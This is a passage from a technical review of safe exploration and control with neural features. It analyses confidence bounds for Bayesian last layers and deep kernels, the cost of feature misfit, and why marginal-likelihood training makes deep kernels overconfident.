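The trained features met the 90% target for δ = 0.1, though only just in high noise, where the margin of error was 3.7 percentage points. In low noise, changing δ made no difference. Lew and colleagues suspect that most of those failures came from how they computed reachable sets. The theorem assumes exact sets, but their method samples 1,000 to 2,500 combinations of weights and noise and can miss extreme states.

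The third row is the most informative for safety. It uses random Fourier features, which are sines and cosines with randomly drawn frequencies. These features were fixed in advance and had a calibrated prior, so they met the other conditions about as well as the trained features did. But the robot hit an obstacle in 16% of runs, although δ allowed failures of any kind in at most 10%. Lew and colleagues attribute the poor results to substantial violations of the second assumption, and neither σ nor β reflects such violations.

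They also ran the system on a 16-kilogram robot that floats on air bearings over a granite table. In the experiment they analyse, the robot first used almost no thrust while it learned the tilt of the table. It then learned its own inertia from two bolder manoeuvres and reached the goal without violating any constraints. In other runs, noisy measurements and differences between the simulator and the robot sometimes made the weights adapt incorrectly. The planner then found no safe route to the goal, and the robot stayed in its initial region.

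### A heating network with a recurrent model

*Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* (Boca de Giuli, La Bella and colleagues, 2026) adds a limit on exploration. The controller uses model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first part of the plan and replans. The model is a recurrent network whose hidden state z summarises the past inputs and evolves as z′ = F(z, u), where u is the control. The output is θ\*ᵀz plus measurement noise. The hidden state therefore serves as the feature vector, and the controller learns only θ\*.

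They assume that the function F is known and the hidden state is accessible, which means taking the earlier layers to be exactly right. This assumption is in the problem statement rather than among their four numbered assumptions. It makes the method fast because the controller can compute all future features exactly for any planned inputs, so it doesn't need the reachable sets that Lew and colleagues had to approximate.

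The numbered assumptions are a known limit on the initial error in the weights, a terminal region in which the system can remain safely, a cost that doesn't change too sharply with the output, and a technical condition on the penalty used to encourage exploration. The confidence bound is the one derived above. The proof also improves a detail of the earlier work by Lew and colleagues, who multiply B by the square root of a ratio, the largest eigenvalue of V₀ divided by the smallest eigenvalue of V. If the eigenvalues of V₀ range from 1 to 100, this factor is 10 before any data arrive, and Lew and colleagues added a penalty to the training to keep it down. Boca de Giuli and colleagues show that a factor of 1 is always enough, because V is never smaller than V₀.

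The controller solves two planning problems to decide when to stop exploring. The pessimistic one requires the whole confidence interval to satisfy the constraints. In the optimistic one, the controller may choose any weights consistent with the intervals. It explores if the two costs differ by more than 2LκH, where L limits how fast the cost changes with the output, κ is a tolerance chosen by the engineer, and H is the number of steps planned ahead.

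By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, all the planning problems remain solvable, the system stays safe and each exploration phase ends after finitely many rounds. The controller's planned cost is then within 2LκH of the cost of the best plan that a controller knowing θ\* could make under slightly tighter constraints.

Exploration is guaranteed to end. A measurement counts as informative only if βσ ≥ κ, and with a finite number of features, the determinant argument from the neural bandit proofs limits how often σ can be that large. The growth of β is too slow to change this.

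They tested the controller in a one-day simulation of a district heating network with one heating station and five customers. The controller set the temperature of the water leaving the station and had to keep the station's power and the temperature at the farthest customer within limits. The model had only six hidden units.

| Strategy | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| Constant supply temperature of 80 °C | €7,458.89 |
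| Predictive control with known weights | €7,199.90 |
| Predictive control with learned weights | €7,207.62 |

The learning controller achieved 97% of the possible saving. It stopped exploring at about 4 a.m., and the true outputs stayed inside their intervals all day, including when the minimum temperature rose from 60 to 70 °C at 7 a.m. However, the hidden layers came from the same model that supplied the true weights θ\*, so the simulation doesn't test what happens when the features are wrong. The initial guess was also favorable: it was 0.3θ\*, so every weight started with the right sign and in the right proportion to the others.

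### What a small misfit costs

Now suppose the features can only approximate the true function. Let θ\* be the best weights, and write f(x) = θ\*ᵀφ(x) + m(x), where the misfit m(x) is at most ε in size everywhere. The observations are then y = Φθ\* + m + η, where m without an argument is the vector of misfits at the measured inputs. Repeating the calculation gives two new terms in the error f(x) − μ(x):

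m(x) − φ(x)ᵀV⁻¹Φᵀm.

The first is the misfit at x itself, which is at most ε. The second is the effect of fitting the weights to distorted data. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its size is at most

√(φ(x)ᵀV⁻¹φ(x)) · √(mᵀΦV⁻¹Φᵀm).

The first factor is σ(x)/√λ. Since V is at least as large as ΦᵀΦ, the matrix ΦV⁻¹Φᵀ can't lengthen a vector, so the second factor is at most the length of m. That length is at most ε√t, because m has t entries of size at most ε. The complete bound is

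|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ (β + ε√(t/λ)) σ(x) + ε.

With λ = 1, ε = 0.05 and t = 400, the multiplier rises by 0.05 × 20 = 1, from 2.15 to 3.15 in the example with 64 features. A smaller λ makes the increase larger, and with λ = 0.01 the same misfit would add 10.

The factor √t appears because misfits don't cancel the way noise does. If predictions from the features are always slightly too low in one region, 400 measurements there give 400 errors with the same sign. The table shows the half-width of the interval at a typical measured input when the measurements are spread evenly over all 64 feature directions.

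| Observations | σ | Half-width if the features are exact | Half-width with ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.62 | 1.13 | 1.50 |
| 400 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.67 |

The half-width tends to zero when the features are exact, but with a misfit of ε it can't fall below ε(1 + √d), which is 0.45 here, or nine times the misfit.

A simple example shows that this amplification can occur. Take a model with a single feature φ(x) = x and a true function that is +0.05 near x = 0.1 and −0.05 near x = 1. The best weight is zero, with ε = 0.05. After 400 noise-free measurements at x = 0.1, with V₀ = λ = 1, V is 5 and the fitted weight is 0.4. The model predicts 0.4 at x = 1, where the true value is −0.05, so the error is 0.45. The two misfit terms allow an error of up to 0.50. A safe exploration algorithm can make this kind of error because it measures many times inside the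 safe set and then extrapolates across its edge.

For example, suppose an untried input has μ = 0.25 and σ = 0.1 after 400 observations, and the safety threshold is 0. If the algorithm ignores the misfit, the lower end of the interval is 0.25 − 0.215 ≈ 0.04, so the algorithm may try the input. If it includes both extra terms, the lower end is about −0.12 and the input stays outside the safe set.

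Lew and colleagues derive the same √t term in an appendix, for a confidence set on the weights, but leave extending their safety theorem to future work. A planner would also have to add ε to the noise at every predicted step, because the confidence ellipsoid covers only the weights. Lew and colleagues argue from their experiments that the assumption of exactness isn't limiting when the features are expressive enough.

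Misfits cause another problem for the heating controller because it intersects each new interval with all the earlier ones, so a lower limit that is too high at some point never comes down again. But if the lower limit ever exceeds the upper one, the engineer learns that the interval has failed somewhere.

In practice, it is hard to find a valid ε for a trained network. The safety proof needs an upper bound on the misfit over the whole domain, including places the robot has never been. A test set gives only the largest misfit among the tested inputs, which may be smaller than the largest misfit over the domain.

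### Features with a known error

For some fixed features, theory supplies this limit. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (Jagdt, Menn and colleagues, 2026) approximates a Gaussian process by linear regression on sines and cosines whose frequencies lie on a regular grid chosen in advance. Each frequency has a weight, and for the squared exponential kernel the weights fall off like a Gaussian as the frequency rises. The model keeps only the frequencies with the largest weights.

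They assume that the unknown function g belongs to the RKHS of the full, infinite set of frequencies, with norm at most B. The retained frequencies can represent only a part of it, the projection Pg. The difference g − Pg is the projection error, and it plays the role of the misfit. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ at all inputs and steps:

|g(x) − μ(x)| ≤ |g(x) − Pg(x)| + βσ(x).

In this case β is the multiplier derived above plus a term for the projection errors at the measured inputs. By the same argument as before, this term is at most ε√(t/λ), where ε is the largest projection error.

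Jagdt and colleagues give a formula for ε. They prove that the projection error is at most 2B times the square root of the sum of the dropped weights, and they bound this sum by an integral that a computer can evaluate. For a one-dimensional kernel with length 0.5, variance 0.5 and period 15 (the scale of their numerical illustration) and B = 1, summing the dropped weights directly gives a projection error of at most 0.17 with 10 frequencies, 0.004 with 20 and about 0.00001 with 30.

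An engineer can therefore make the misfit negligible by adding features. In a simulated pendulum experiment, Jagdt and colleagues set a target projection error of one hundredth of the noise level. With 400 observations, an error of that size adds at most 0.2 to the multiplier, compared with a norm bound of 20. The algorithm explored about as well as one using a full Gaussian process, and its computing time hardly depended on the number of initial samples.

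However, the number of features required grows rapidly with the number of inputs. If 20 frequencies in each direction are enough for one input, the same cut-off for a controller with ten settings requires about 26 trillion features. A trained network might need only 64, but there is no comparable formula for its ε.

The method also needs a valid B for the chosen kernel. In the pendulum experiment, Jagdt and colleagues estimated B offline from noise-free samples, which are rarely available for a real system. They also fitted the kernel's few parameters to the initial safe data before fixing them, which mildly breaches the rule that features must not depend on the noise.

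An engineer could use fewer features by also optimising the frequencies, as an older method called sparse spectrum regression does. Jagdt and colleagues report that this fits well in practice, but that the optimisation finds only local optima, so nobody has been able to prove a guarantee for the result.

### Refitting the features during learning

Many practical algorithms also retrain the whole network as data arrive. The best-known example is the neural-linear bandit, which runs Bayesian linear regression on the last hidden layer, uses the resulting uncertainty to choose actions, and periodically retrains the layers below. In 2018, Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek compared this design with many other Bayesian networks, using Thompson sampling. It did well consistently, while several methods that had performed well on fixed data sets did poorly when their actions determined the data they were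 trained on.

Retraining changes the features, which makes the old V out of date. Suppose λ = 1 and V = diag(100, 1), so the algorithm has explored the first feature thoroughly and the second not at all. Then σ is 0.1 for an input with features (1, 0) and 1 for an input with features (0, 1). If retraining swaps the two features and their last-layer weights, the network makes the same predictions as before, but the old V now gives σ = 0.1 for the unexplored input. The algorithm must therefore recompute V from all the stored inputs whenever the features change.

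A system with limited memory may have discarded those inputs. Zahavy and Mannor addressed this in 2019 by choosing a new prior for the last layer after each retraining, so that the uncertainty under the new features matches the uncertainty under the old ones as closely as possible. This prevents retraining from abruptly erasing the earlier uncertainty estimates, but it also carries over any errors in the old σ.

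Recomputing V exactly after retraining doesn't restore the confidence bound, because the new features depend on the noise in the old rewards and require their own values of B and ε. Retraining probably reduces ε where there are data, but it may increase ε elsewhere.

In 2020, Xu, Wen, Zhao and Gu proved a regret bound that grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors, for an algorithm that retrains the network but uses upper confidence bounds only for the last layer. However, the proof again relies on a network wide enough to be in the kernel regime.

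Harrison, Willes and Snoek introduced variational Bayesian last layers in 2024. The method learns the uncertainty together with the features. The mean and covariance of the last-layer weights become parameters of the network, and training maximises a lower bound on the marginal likelihood. For regression with fixed features and noise variance, the full-covariance Gaussian that maximises this bound is exactly the posterior derived above, so the method gives the same σ as ordinary Bayesian regression if training converges. Prediction needs only one pass through the network. Harrison and colleagues reported better accuracy and calibration than earlier methods on standard benchmarks.

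Brunzema and co-authors (2025) adapted the method to Bayesian optimisation. Their algorithm usually updates only the last layer, using the exact formulas, and occasionally retrains the whole network. It found good inputs as quickly as well-tuned Gaussian processes on standard test problems, and more quickly on problems where the inputs interact in complicated ways. Between retrainings, the last layer follows the exact equations for fixed features. The time-uniform bound still doesn't cover it, because its starting point already depends on the noise in the data used to learn those features.

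## When does a kernel error bound hold for a deep kernel?

An error bound holds for a deep kernel under the same conditions as for any other kernel. The true function must have a bounded norm under the kernel in use, and the kernel must not depend on the noise in the measurements that enter the bound. Training the network on separate data meets the second condition. The first is harder to meet because training changes the norm, and a published argument that training doesn't increase it contains an error.

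### Which functions a deep kernel can represent

A deep kernel has the form k_g(x, x') = k(g(x), g(x')), where g is a neural network and k is an ordinary kernel, usually the squared exponential. Its RKHS contains the functions f(x) = h(g(x)), where h belongs to the RKHS of k. This is because an RKHS is built from weighted sums of kernel functions, and each sum Σ cᵢ k(g(x), g(xᵢ)) is a function in the RKHS of k evaluated at g(x). Functions h that differ only at points the network never outputs give the same f, and the norm of f is the smallest norm among them.

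In a Bayesian last layer, h must be a weighted sum of the features. A deep kernel lets h be almost any smooth function of them, so the same network can represent many more functions. But f still depends on x only through g(x). If the network maps two inputs to the same features, every function in the space has the same value at both, and a noise-free measurement at one reduces the predictive standard deviation σ at the other to zero. If the true values at the two inputs differ by 0.2, the misspecification error ε is at least 0.1, however much data the algorithm collects.

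Papers on certified control often defend the norm assumption by pointing out that the squared exponential kernel can approximate any continuous function. This defence carries over to a deep kernel only if the network maps different inputs to different features. A network with fewer outputs than inputs can't do this, because a continuous map from a square to a line always sends at least two points to the same value.

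### Two inputs with similar features

Suppose the true function is +1 at one input and −1 at another, and the deep kernel's value for the pair is ρ, with k(x, x) = 1. The smallest norm that any function with these two values can have is

√(yᵀK⁻¹y) = √(2/(1 − ρ)), where y = (1, −1) and K is the 2 × 2 kernel matrix.

Suppose the algorithm measures the first input without noise. It predicts ρ at the second input, so the error there is 1 + ρ and σ is √(1 − ρ²). The table compares the interval for the function's actual norm with the interval for B = 1.41, the correct norm when ρ = 0.

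| ρ | Norm needed | σ at the second input | Error | Half-width with the norm needed | Half-width with B = 1.41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.87 | 1.5 | 1.73 | 1.22 |
| 0.9 | 4.47 | 0.44 | 1.9 | 1.95 | 0.62 |
| 0.99 | 14.1 | 0.14 | 1.99 | 1.995 | 0.20 |

With the correct norm, the interval always contains the true value, and it widens slightly as ρ rises because the increase in the norm outweighs the drop in σ. If B stays at 1.41, the interval fails as soon as ρ exceeds ⅓. At ρ = 0.99 it runs from 0.79 to 1.19, so with a safety threshold of 0 the algorithm would certify an input whose true value is −1.

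If the true function is +1 at both inputs, the norm needed is √(2/(1 + ρ)), which falls from 1.41 to 1.00 as ρ goes from 0 to 0.99, so keeping the old B is safe. A higher ρ therefore helps if the two inputs are alike and does harm if they aren't.

The same trade-off applies to any number of inputs. Suppose the base kernel and the deep kernel both equal 1 when their two arguments are equal. Their kernel matrices then have the same diagonal, so the eigenvalues of the difference K_g − K sum to zero. Unless the two matrices are identical, at least one eigenvalue is negative, so some function has a larger norm under the deep kernel than the base kernel. A network can therefore reduce the norm of some functions only by increasing the norm of others.

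### Designing controllers with deep kernels

*Promises of Deep Kernel Learning for Control Synthesis* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) uses deep kernels to design controllers for simulated vehicles and other systems with unknown dynamics. The controller chooses one of a few actions at each step. The next state is an unknown function of the current state and the action, plus Gaussian noise. A temporal logic formula describes the task, such as always avoiding a parked car and eventually reaching a goal.

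The method divides the state space into regions and builds an interval Markov decision process, a finite model with lower and upper limits on the probability of moving from one region to another under each action. To find these limits, the method encloses the network between linear functions, which gives a box containing the network's outputs for the whole region. It then computes the ranges of the Gaussian process's mean and variance over this box and converts them into probability limits. Existing software finds the strategy with the highest worst-case probability of completing the task.

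A theorem extends the resulting probability limits to the real system, assuming that each component of the dynamics is a random draw from the Gaussian process. The proof uses the deep kernel as the covariance. Under this assumption, the values at two inputs with ρ = 0.99 differ by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation √(2(1 − ρ)) = 0.14. The difference of 2 in the example above would be a 14-standard-deviation event, so the assumption effectively rules it out. The process also isn't a prior belief in the ordinary sense, because the network has already learned from data on the same dynamics.

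The systems had two, three and five state variables. For the five-dimensional car, the network learned from 50,000 transitions per action, while the Gaussian process predicted from only 250 of them. The table shows the largest error and the largest standard deviation over 100,000 test states, each combined over all state variables.

| Model | 2D error / σ | 3D error / σ | 5D error / σ |
|---|---|---|---|
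| Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel | 0.68 / 0.35 | 1.85 / 0.53 | 0.75 / 0.78 |
| Network, with a Gaussian process for its remaining error | 0.06 / 0.32 | 0.12 / 0.52 | 0.29 / 0.78 |
| Deep kernel on a single network output | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.09 / 0.15 | 0.13 / 0.18 |

The deep kernel had a much smaller σ than the other two models, which made the finite model more precise. In an overtaking task with the three-dimensional car, the method was inconclusive about the 95% target for 13% of the state space, compared with 20% for the ordinary Gaussian process. Building the first version of the model took 434 minutes instead of 4,876.

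The model in the second row is the more cautious design. Its network changes only the prediction, and the Gaussian process keeps a fixed kernel on the raw inputs, so a badly trained network can't make σ too small by merging inputs. But it was too slow for the overtaking task, where the computation had covered only three of the seven actions after more than 5,000 minutes.

In the deep kernel in the table, the base kernel for each state variable takes only the network's prediction of that variable as input. For the five-dimensional car, the features therefore lie on a line. For the error bound to hold, two states with the same predicted speed must also have the same true speed at the next step, because no function in the model can distinguish them. The model can correct the network's predictions only by mapping each predicted value to another value, for instance by replacing every predicted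 0.5 with 0.6.

Reed and colleagues warn that a poorly trained network may lead the kernel to underestimate uncertainty, and they found one such case. For one of the four actions in the two-dimensional system, the true dynamics fell within two standard deviations of only 21% of the predictions. Adding a layer or changing the training settings raised this figure above 95%. They found the problem more likely in low-dimensional systems, where an ordinary Gaussian process already works well. They could detect it because they knew the true dynamics, which an engineer with a real system would not know.

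They also tested the finished controllers in simulation, with 1,000 runs from each of a few starting regions. In one region, where the computed probability of success was between 0.70 and 1, every run succeeded. These tests agree with the limits, but they cover only a small part of the state space.

### An error bound for bounded noise

Reed and colleagues later dropped the assumption of a random draw and returned to a fixed function with norm at most B. They also assumed that the noise always lies between −R and R, which is realistic for many machines.

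The prediction at x is a weighted sum of the observations, μ(x) = w(x)ᵀy, where the weights w(x) depend only on the kernel, the inputs and λ. The error therefore has two parts, one that would be present without noise and one due to the noise:

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ σ(x)√(B² − c) + noise term.

The number c measures how much of the norm allowance B² the data already account for. It is a lower limit on fᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹f, where f is here the vector of true values at the measured inputs. Since those values are unknown, the algorithm sets c to the smallest value this expression takes when f is replaced by y minus any possible noise vector. In the two-point example, c = 1, and with B = 14.1 the bound is 0.141 × √199 = 1.99. This exactly equals the error, so the first term leaves no margin to compensate for a B that is too small.

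The noise term comes in two versions:

| Version | Noise term | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | R‖w(x)‖√(2 log(2/δ)) | probability at least 1 − δ at each input separately |
| Deterministic | R Σ \|wᵢ(x)\| | always, at every input |

If the prediction gives equal weight to 100 measurements, each weight is 0.01. The deterministic noise term is then R, since all the errors could have the same sign. The probabilistic term, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality for sums of independent bounded variables, is 0.27R with δ = 0.05. Both versions hold for any positive λ, unlike the bound of Chowdhury and Gopalan.

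Reed and colleagues compared the bounds on several simulated systems, using the same B for the ordinary and deep kernels. The table gives averages over 10,000 test points, summed over all state variables. The noise was at most 0.1 per variable, or 0.2 for the five-dimensional car.

| System and kernel | True error | Deterministic bound | Probabilistic bound | Chowdhury–Gopalan bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
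| 2D linear, squared exponential | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 7.53 |
| 2D linear, deep kernel | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 3.66 |
| 3D car, squared exponential | 0.10 | 1.96 | 1.13 | 13.67 |
| 3D car, deep kernel | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 4.32 |
| 5D car, squared exponential | 0.51 | 10.33 | 5.60 | 22.63 |
| 5D car, deep kernel | 0.06 | 1.48 | 0.46 | 6.82 |

For the five-dimensional car, the deep kernel made the deterministic bound seven times tighter. It also reduced the true error, so part of the gain comes from better predictions. The tighter bound is valid only if B still limits the norm under the deep kernel.

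### Can the deep kernel keep the old norm bound?

Reed and colleagues argue that a deep kernel can reduce σ without increasing B. By the identity from the first section, σ(x) is the worst interpolation error at x over all functions of norm 1. Reducing σ with the same B therefore assumes that the true function lies in a smaller set, and this stronger assumption needs its own justification.

They justify it with a proposition by Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2022), in *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression*. It states that

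‖f‖ ≤ (largest value of |f|) / √(smallest kernel value between any two inputs).

A network usually makes inputs more alike, which raises the smallest kernel value and lowers the right-hand side. If the proposition were true, a B calculated from this formula for the base kernel would also be large enough for the deep kernel. Reed and colleagues conclude only that a norm no larger than before is "feasible".

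But the two-point example contradicts the proposition. With ρ = 0.99, the formula gives 1/√0.99 = 1.005, while the function's norm is at least 14.1. The formula's value is too small whenever ρ exceeds ⅓. It is also too small for a squared exponential kernel if the function goes smoothly from +1 to −1 across a short interval whose ends have kernel value 0.99.

The mistake is in the last step of the proof. The norm of f is the smallest c for which c²k(x, x') − f(x)f(x') is a valid kernel, meaning its matrices have no negative eigenvalues. Jackson and colleagues choose c so that c²k(x, x') is at least |f(x)f(x')| for each pair of inputs. This makes every entry of the matrix non-negative, but not necessarily its eigenvalues. In the example, the matrix has about 0.01 on the diagonal and 2 elsewhere, so one eigenvalue is about −1.99.

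No formula of this kind can work for the squared exponential kernel, because it accounts for how large f is but not for how fast f varies. A function can stay between −1 and 1 while oscillating arbitrarily fast, and its norm grows without limit as the oscillation gets faster. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) cites a 2025 journal version of the paper, which may treat the norm differently.

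Reed and colleagues also checked the smallest kernel value over 50,000 random test points. For the first variable of the two-dimensional linear system, it rose from about 0.00000002 with the squared exponential kernel to 0.19 with the deep kernel. This means the network has made distant inputs much more alike, which raises the norm of any function that takes different values at them. Reed and colleagues, however, take such an increase as support for keeping B.

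In the experiments, Reed and colleagues used B = 10 for both kernels. They calculated a norm bound for each system by a method of Hashimoto and colleagues, then increased it as a precaution. The faulty formula would instead give about 7,500 for the ordinary kernel and 2.3 for the deep kernel, since the largest value of |f| for this variable is 1. Strictly speaking, no finite B is correct for the ordinary kernel here, because the RKHS of the squared exponential kernel contains no linear function except zero. But functions of finite norm can come as close to a linear one as we like, so this objection matters less than the change of kernel.

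Keeping B is reasonable if the network predicts f accurately. Suppose its output were exactly f and the base kernel had length scale 1. The two inputs with values +1 and −1 would then have features 2 apart, so ρ = exp(−2) = 0.14, and fitting both values would take a norm of only 1.52. In general, B remains valid if f(x) = h(g(x)) for some h with norm at most B. An accurate network makes h almost a straight line, and a function of moderate norm can closely approximate such a line over a limited range.

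The benchmarks favoured accurate networks. Reed and colleagues drew the training inputs uniformly from the whole domain, which left no large unexplored areas. They also chose each network's size by checking whether the error bounds remained valid. The bounds contained the true values in their tests, with a wide margin on average, but partly because of this selection. An engineer who doesn't know the true dynamics can't choose a network this way.

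Safe exploration starts with data from a small safe region, and a network trained there may be inaccurate outside it. Data can sometimes prove that B is too small, because c cannot exceed B² if B is valid. In the two-point example with B = 1.41, c rises to 200, but only after the algorithm has measured both inputs, including the unsafe one.

### Does the network depend on the noise?

The proof of the probabilistic bound treats the weights w(x) as fixed when it applies Hoeffding's inequality. If the network has learned from the same noisy observations, the weights depend on the noise and the inequality no longer applies. The deterministic bound allows for the worst possible noise vector, so it holds however the network was trained, as long as B is valid for the resulting kernel.

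In the earlier example, a network memorised the noise at 100 inputs, and its predictions were wrong by 0.99R. The true function was zero, so B can be zero and only the noise term remains. The deterministic noise term is 0.99R, which just covers the error. The probabilistic noise term is 0.27R, less than a third of the error.

In the control-synthesis experiments, the prediction points were a subset of each network's training data, so each network had already been trained on the noise in those points. The paper on error bounds also describes pretraining on a larger set and then using "a small subset of the data" for predictions. It used 1,000 training points and 100 prediction points for the two-dimensional linear system, and 10,000 and 250 for the five-dimensional car.

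The effect is probably small here, because a network that fits 10,000 points is unlikely to memorise the noise in 250 of them. It is also easy to remedy, since an engineer with 10,000 measurements can set 250 aside for the bound. Setting data aside is harder when a robot can run only 100 experiments, because every measurement reserved for the bound is one fewer for training the network.

The probabilistic bound also requires the inputs to be independent of the noise. Reed and colleagues assume a data set collected in advance, so the bound applies. In safe exploration, however, each input depends on earlier results. The deterministic bound and the self-normalised bounds of Abbasi-Yadkori and of Chowdhury and Gopalan allow for this.

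### From error bounds to safety certificates

Reed and colleagues then used the bounds to certify that a system with unknown dynamics stays within a safe region. Their tool is a barrier function b(x), which is never negative, is at most b₀ at every starting state and is at least 1 at every unsafe state. Suppose that, from any safe state, its expected value rises by at most r in one step. Then the probability of staying safe for N steps is at least

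1 − b₀ − rN.

This is because the expected value of b can't exceed b₀ + rN after N steps, and entering an unsafe state would raise b to 1. When the dynamics are unknown, the limit r on the expected increase per step must hold for every next state that the error bound allows. A tighter error bound therefore makes it easier to find a barrier function with a small r.

They tested the method with deep kernels on a simulated pendulum under an existing controller and on a four-dimensional linear system. The table shows r and the guaranteed probability over ten steps, which follows from the formula.

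| Error bound | Pendulum: r | Pendulum: ten steps | 4D system: r | 4D system: ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | 0.000001 | over 99.9% | 0.000001 | over 99.9% |
| Deterministic | 0.077 | 23% | 0.172 | 0% |
| Deterministic, Hashimoto and colleagues | 0.499 | 0% | 0.249 | 0% |

With either the Chowdhury and Gopalan bound or the Abbasi-Yadkori bound, the guaranteed probability was zero after three steps for both systems, so only the probabilistic bound gave a useful certificate over ten steps.

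That certificate has a stated confidence of 95%, which allows up to a 5% probability that the data lead to a wrong certificate. However, the theorem gives this confidence for each input separately, while a barrier function needs the error bound to hold throughout the safe region at once. Reed and colleagues extend the theorem to a region by using the largest half-width in that region. This widens the interval at most inputs, but it doesn't establish 95% confidence that the bound holds at every input simultaneously.

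A smaller δ would fix most of this. The pendulum model has 1,600 regions and two state variables, so one could divide δ by 3,200 and apply the theorem at one point per region. The factor √(2 log(2/δ)) would then rise from 2.7 to 4.9, which widens the noise term by about 80%. One would also have to bound how much the error can change within a region. The certificate might well still hold with these corrections, because r is so small, but the published figures don't include them.

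### Shields for reinforcement learning

Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, applied the probabilistic bound to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. A shield between the controller and the machine replaces only the actions that aren't on a list of permitted ones. To make this list, they built an interval Markov decision process from deep-kernel predictions and removed every action whose probability of leading to a violation could exceed the allowed limit.

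The guarantee covers infinitely long runs, so it requires bounded noise. Gaussian noise would eventually produce a disturbance large enough to push the system out of any bounded region. Reed and Lahijanian tested the method on several nonlinear systems, including a spacecraft with six state variables in a flight-approved physics simulator.

They assume that the dynamics have norm at most B for "a given" kernel, but predict with a kernel whose network they train on the data. The guarantee therefore depends on the same unproved step, that B is valid for the trained kernel. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) combines shielding with Gaussian-process models that it updates online. It also starts from a known backup controller and a set of states where that controller is safe. Its lower bound on the probability of staying safe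 likewise depends on smoothness assumptions about the dynamics.

Reed and Lahijanian propose building the shield from the data used to train the controller, but the error bound assumes independent samples. In a continuous run, each state contains the noise from the step before, so the inputs reveal the noise and the probabilistic bound doesn't apply directly. Running separate one-step experiments from randomly chosen states would meet the assumption, but some of those states may be unsafe.

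## Why do trained features make a model overconfident?

A model becomes overconfident when its network gives inputs more similar features than the true function justifies. Each measurement then lowers the predictive standard deviation σ even at inputs it carries little information about. Deep kernels are prone to this because engineers usually train the network by maximising the marginal likelihood, which a flexible network can often raise by making the features of the training inputs more similar.

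Most experiments on this problem measure the average quality of uncertainty estimates over a test set, which is not enough for safety. Suppose 95% of the test inputs lie close to the training data and their intervals always contain the truth, while the intervals for the other 5% never do. The model's nominal 95% intervals would be perfectly calibrated on average, but a safe exploration algorithm would be unprotected as soon as it left the region near the training data.

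### The two terms of the marginal likelihood

For N observations y with kernel matrix K and noise variance λ, the log marginal likelihood is, apart from a constant,

−½ yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y − ½ log det(K + λI).

The data-fit term measures how well the kernel accounts for the observations, and the complexity penalty is large when the kernel allows many different functions. Engineers have long relied on this penalty to prevent overfitting, and it generally works when the kernel has few adjustable parameters. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2021) showed that it can fail when the parameters include all the weights of a network.

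Their analysis starts from the signal variance s², a factor that scales the whole kernel and that almost every implementation learns from the data. Write K = s²K̂ and λ = s²λ̂. The log marginal likelihood becomes

−yᵀ(K̂ + λ̂I)⁻¹y / (2s²) − (N/2) log s² − ½ log det(K̂ + λ̂I).

Setting the derivative with respect to s² to zero gives s² = yᵀ(K̂ + λ̂I)⁻¹y / N. If we substitute this value into the data-fit term, it equals −N/2 for every kernel. Two fully optimised models of the same data can therefore differ only in the complexity penalty,

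(N/2) log s² + ½ log det(K̂ + λ̂I).

The determinant shrinks as the kernel correlates the data points more strongly, because the rows of K̂ become more alike. Ober and colleagues argue that s² cannot fall much without worsening the fit. On this view, a flexible kernel reduces the penalty mainly by correlating all the points as much as it can, including points whose values are unrelated.

### Overfitting in experiments

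Ober and colleagues first tried deep kernel learning on a standard one-dimensional problem with 200 points. Their network had hidden layers of 100 and 50 units and two outputs, which fed a squared exponential kernel. The fitted curve was jagged and extrapolated wildly, while an ordinary Gaussian process fitted the same data smoothly. The same network trained on squared error, with no Gaussian process on top, overfitted less than the deep kernel.

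In five runs from different initial weights, the data-fit term settled near −100, which is −N/2, so the complexity penalty accounted for most of the differences in the final marginal likelihood. The deep kernel's correlation between two chosen inputs and all the others was close to 1. Fits with weaker correlations had a lower marginal likelihood.

They then tested five regression data sets from the UCI repository. The table shows the average log likelihood of the test data, where higher is better. "Full batch" means that every training step used all the data, and "minibatches" means that each step used a random sample of 32 or 100 points.

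| Data set | Ordinary Gaussian process | Network, full batch | Deep kernel, full batch | Deep kernel, minibatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | −0.33 | −132.4 | −67.6 | −1.12 |
| Energy | 0.15 | −0.04 | −2.63 | 1.22 |
| Kin40K | 0.33 | 1.17 | 1.33 | 1.73 |
| Power | 0.07 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| Protein | −1.00 | −1.09 | −1.86 | −1.29 |

With full batches, the deep kernel reached a higher marginal likelihood than the ordinary Gaussian process on all five data sets, or a higher lower bound where the exact value took too much computation. But its test score was worse than the Gaussian process's on four of them. It was also worse than the plain network's on Energy, Power and Protein, though not on Boston or Kin40K.

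On the Boston data, the deep kernel's typical test error was 0.41. If its stated standard deviation was about the same everywhere, its score of −67.6 corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.035, a twelfth of the error. The ordinary Gaussian process had a typical error of 0.37, and its score is about what a standard deviation matching that error would give. These are averages over test points from the same source as the training data, so the experiment doesn't measure how much worse the intervals were far from the data.

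On a subset of 5,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, further training of a pretrained network did not reduce its test accuracy, but training it as part of a deep kernel caused significant overfitting. Keeping the network fixed and training only the Gaussian process gave the best accuracy, by a small margin. Ober and colleagues attribute the deep kernel's overfitting to its loss. Once a plain classifier fits the digits, its loss is close to the minimum of zero, whereas a deep kernel can still lower its loss by reducing the complexity penalty.

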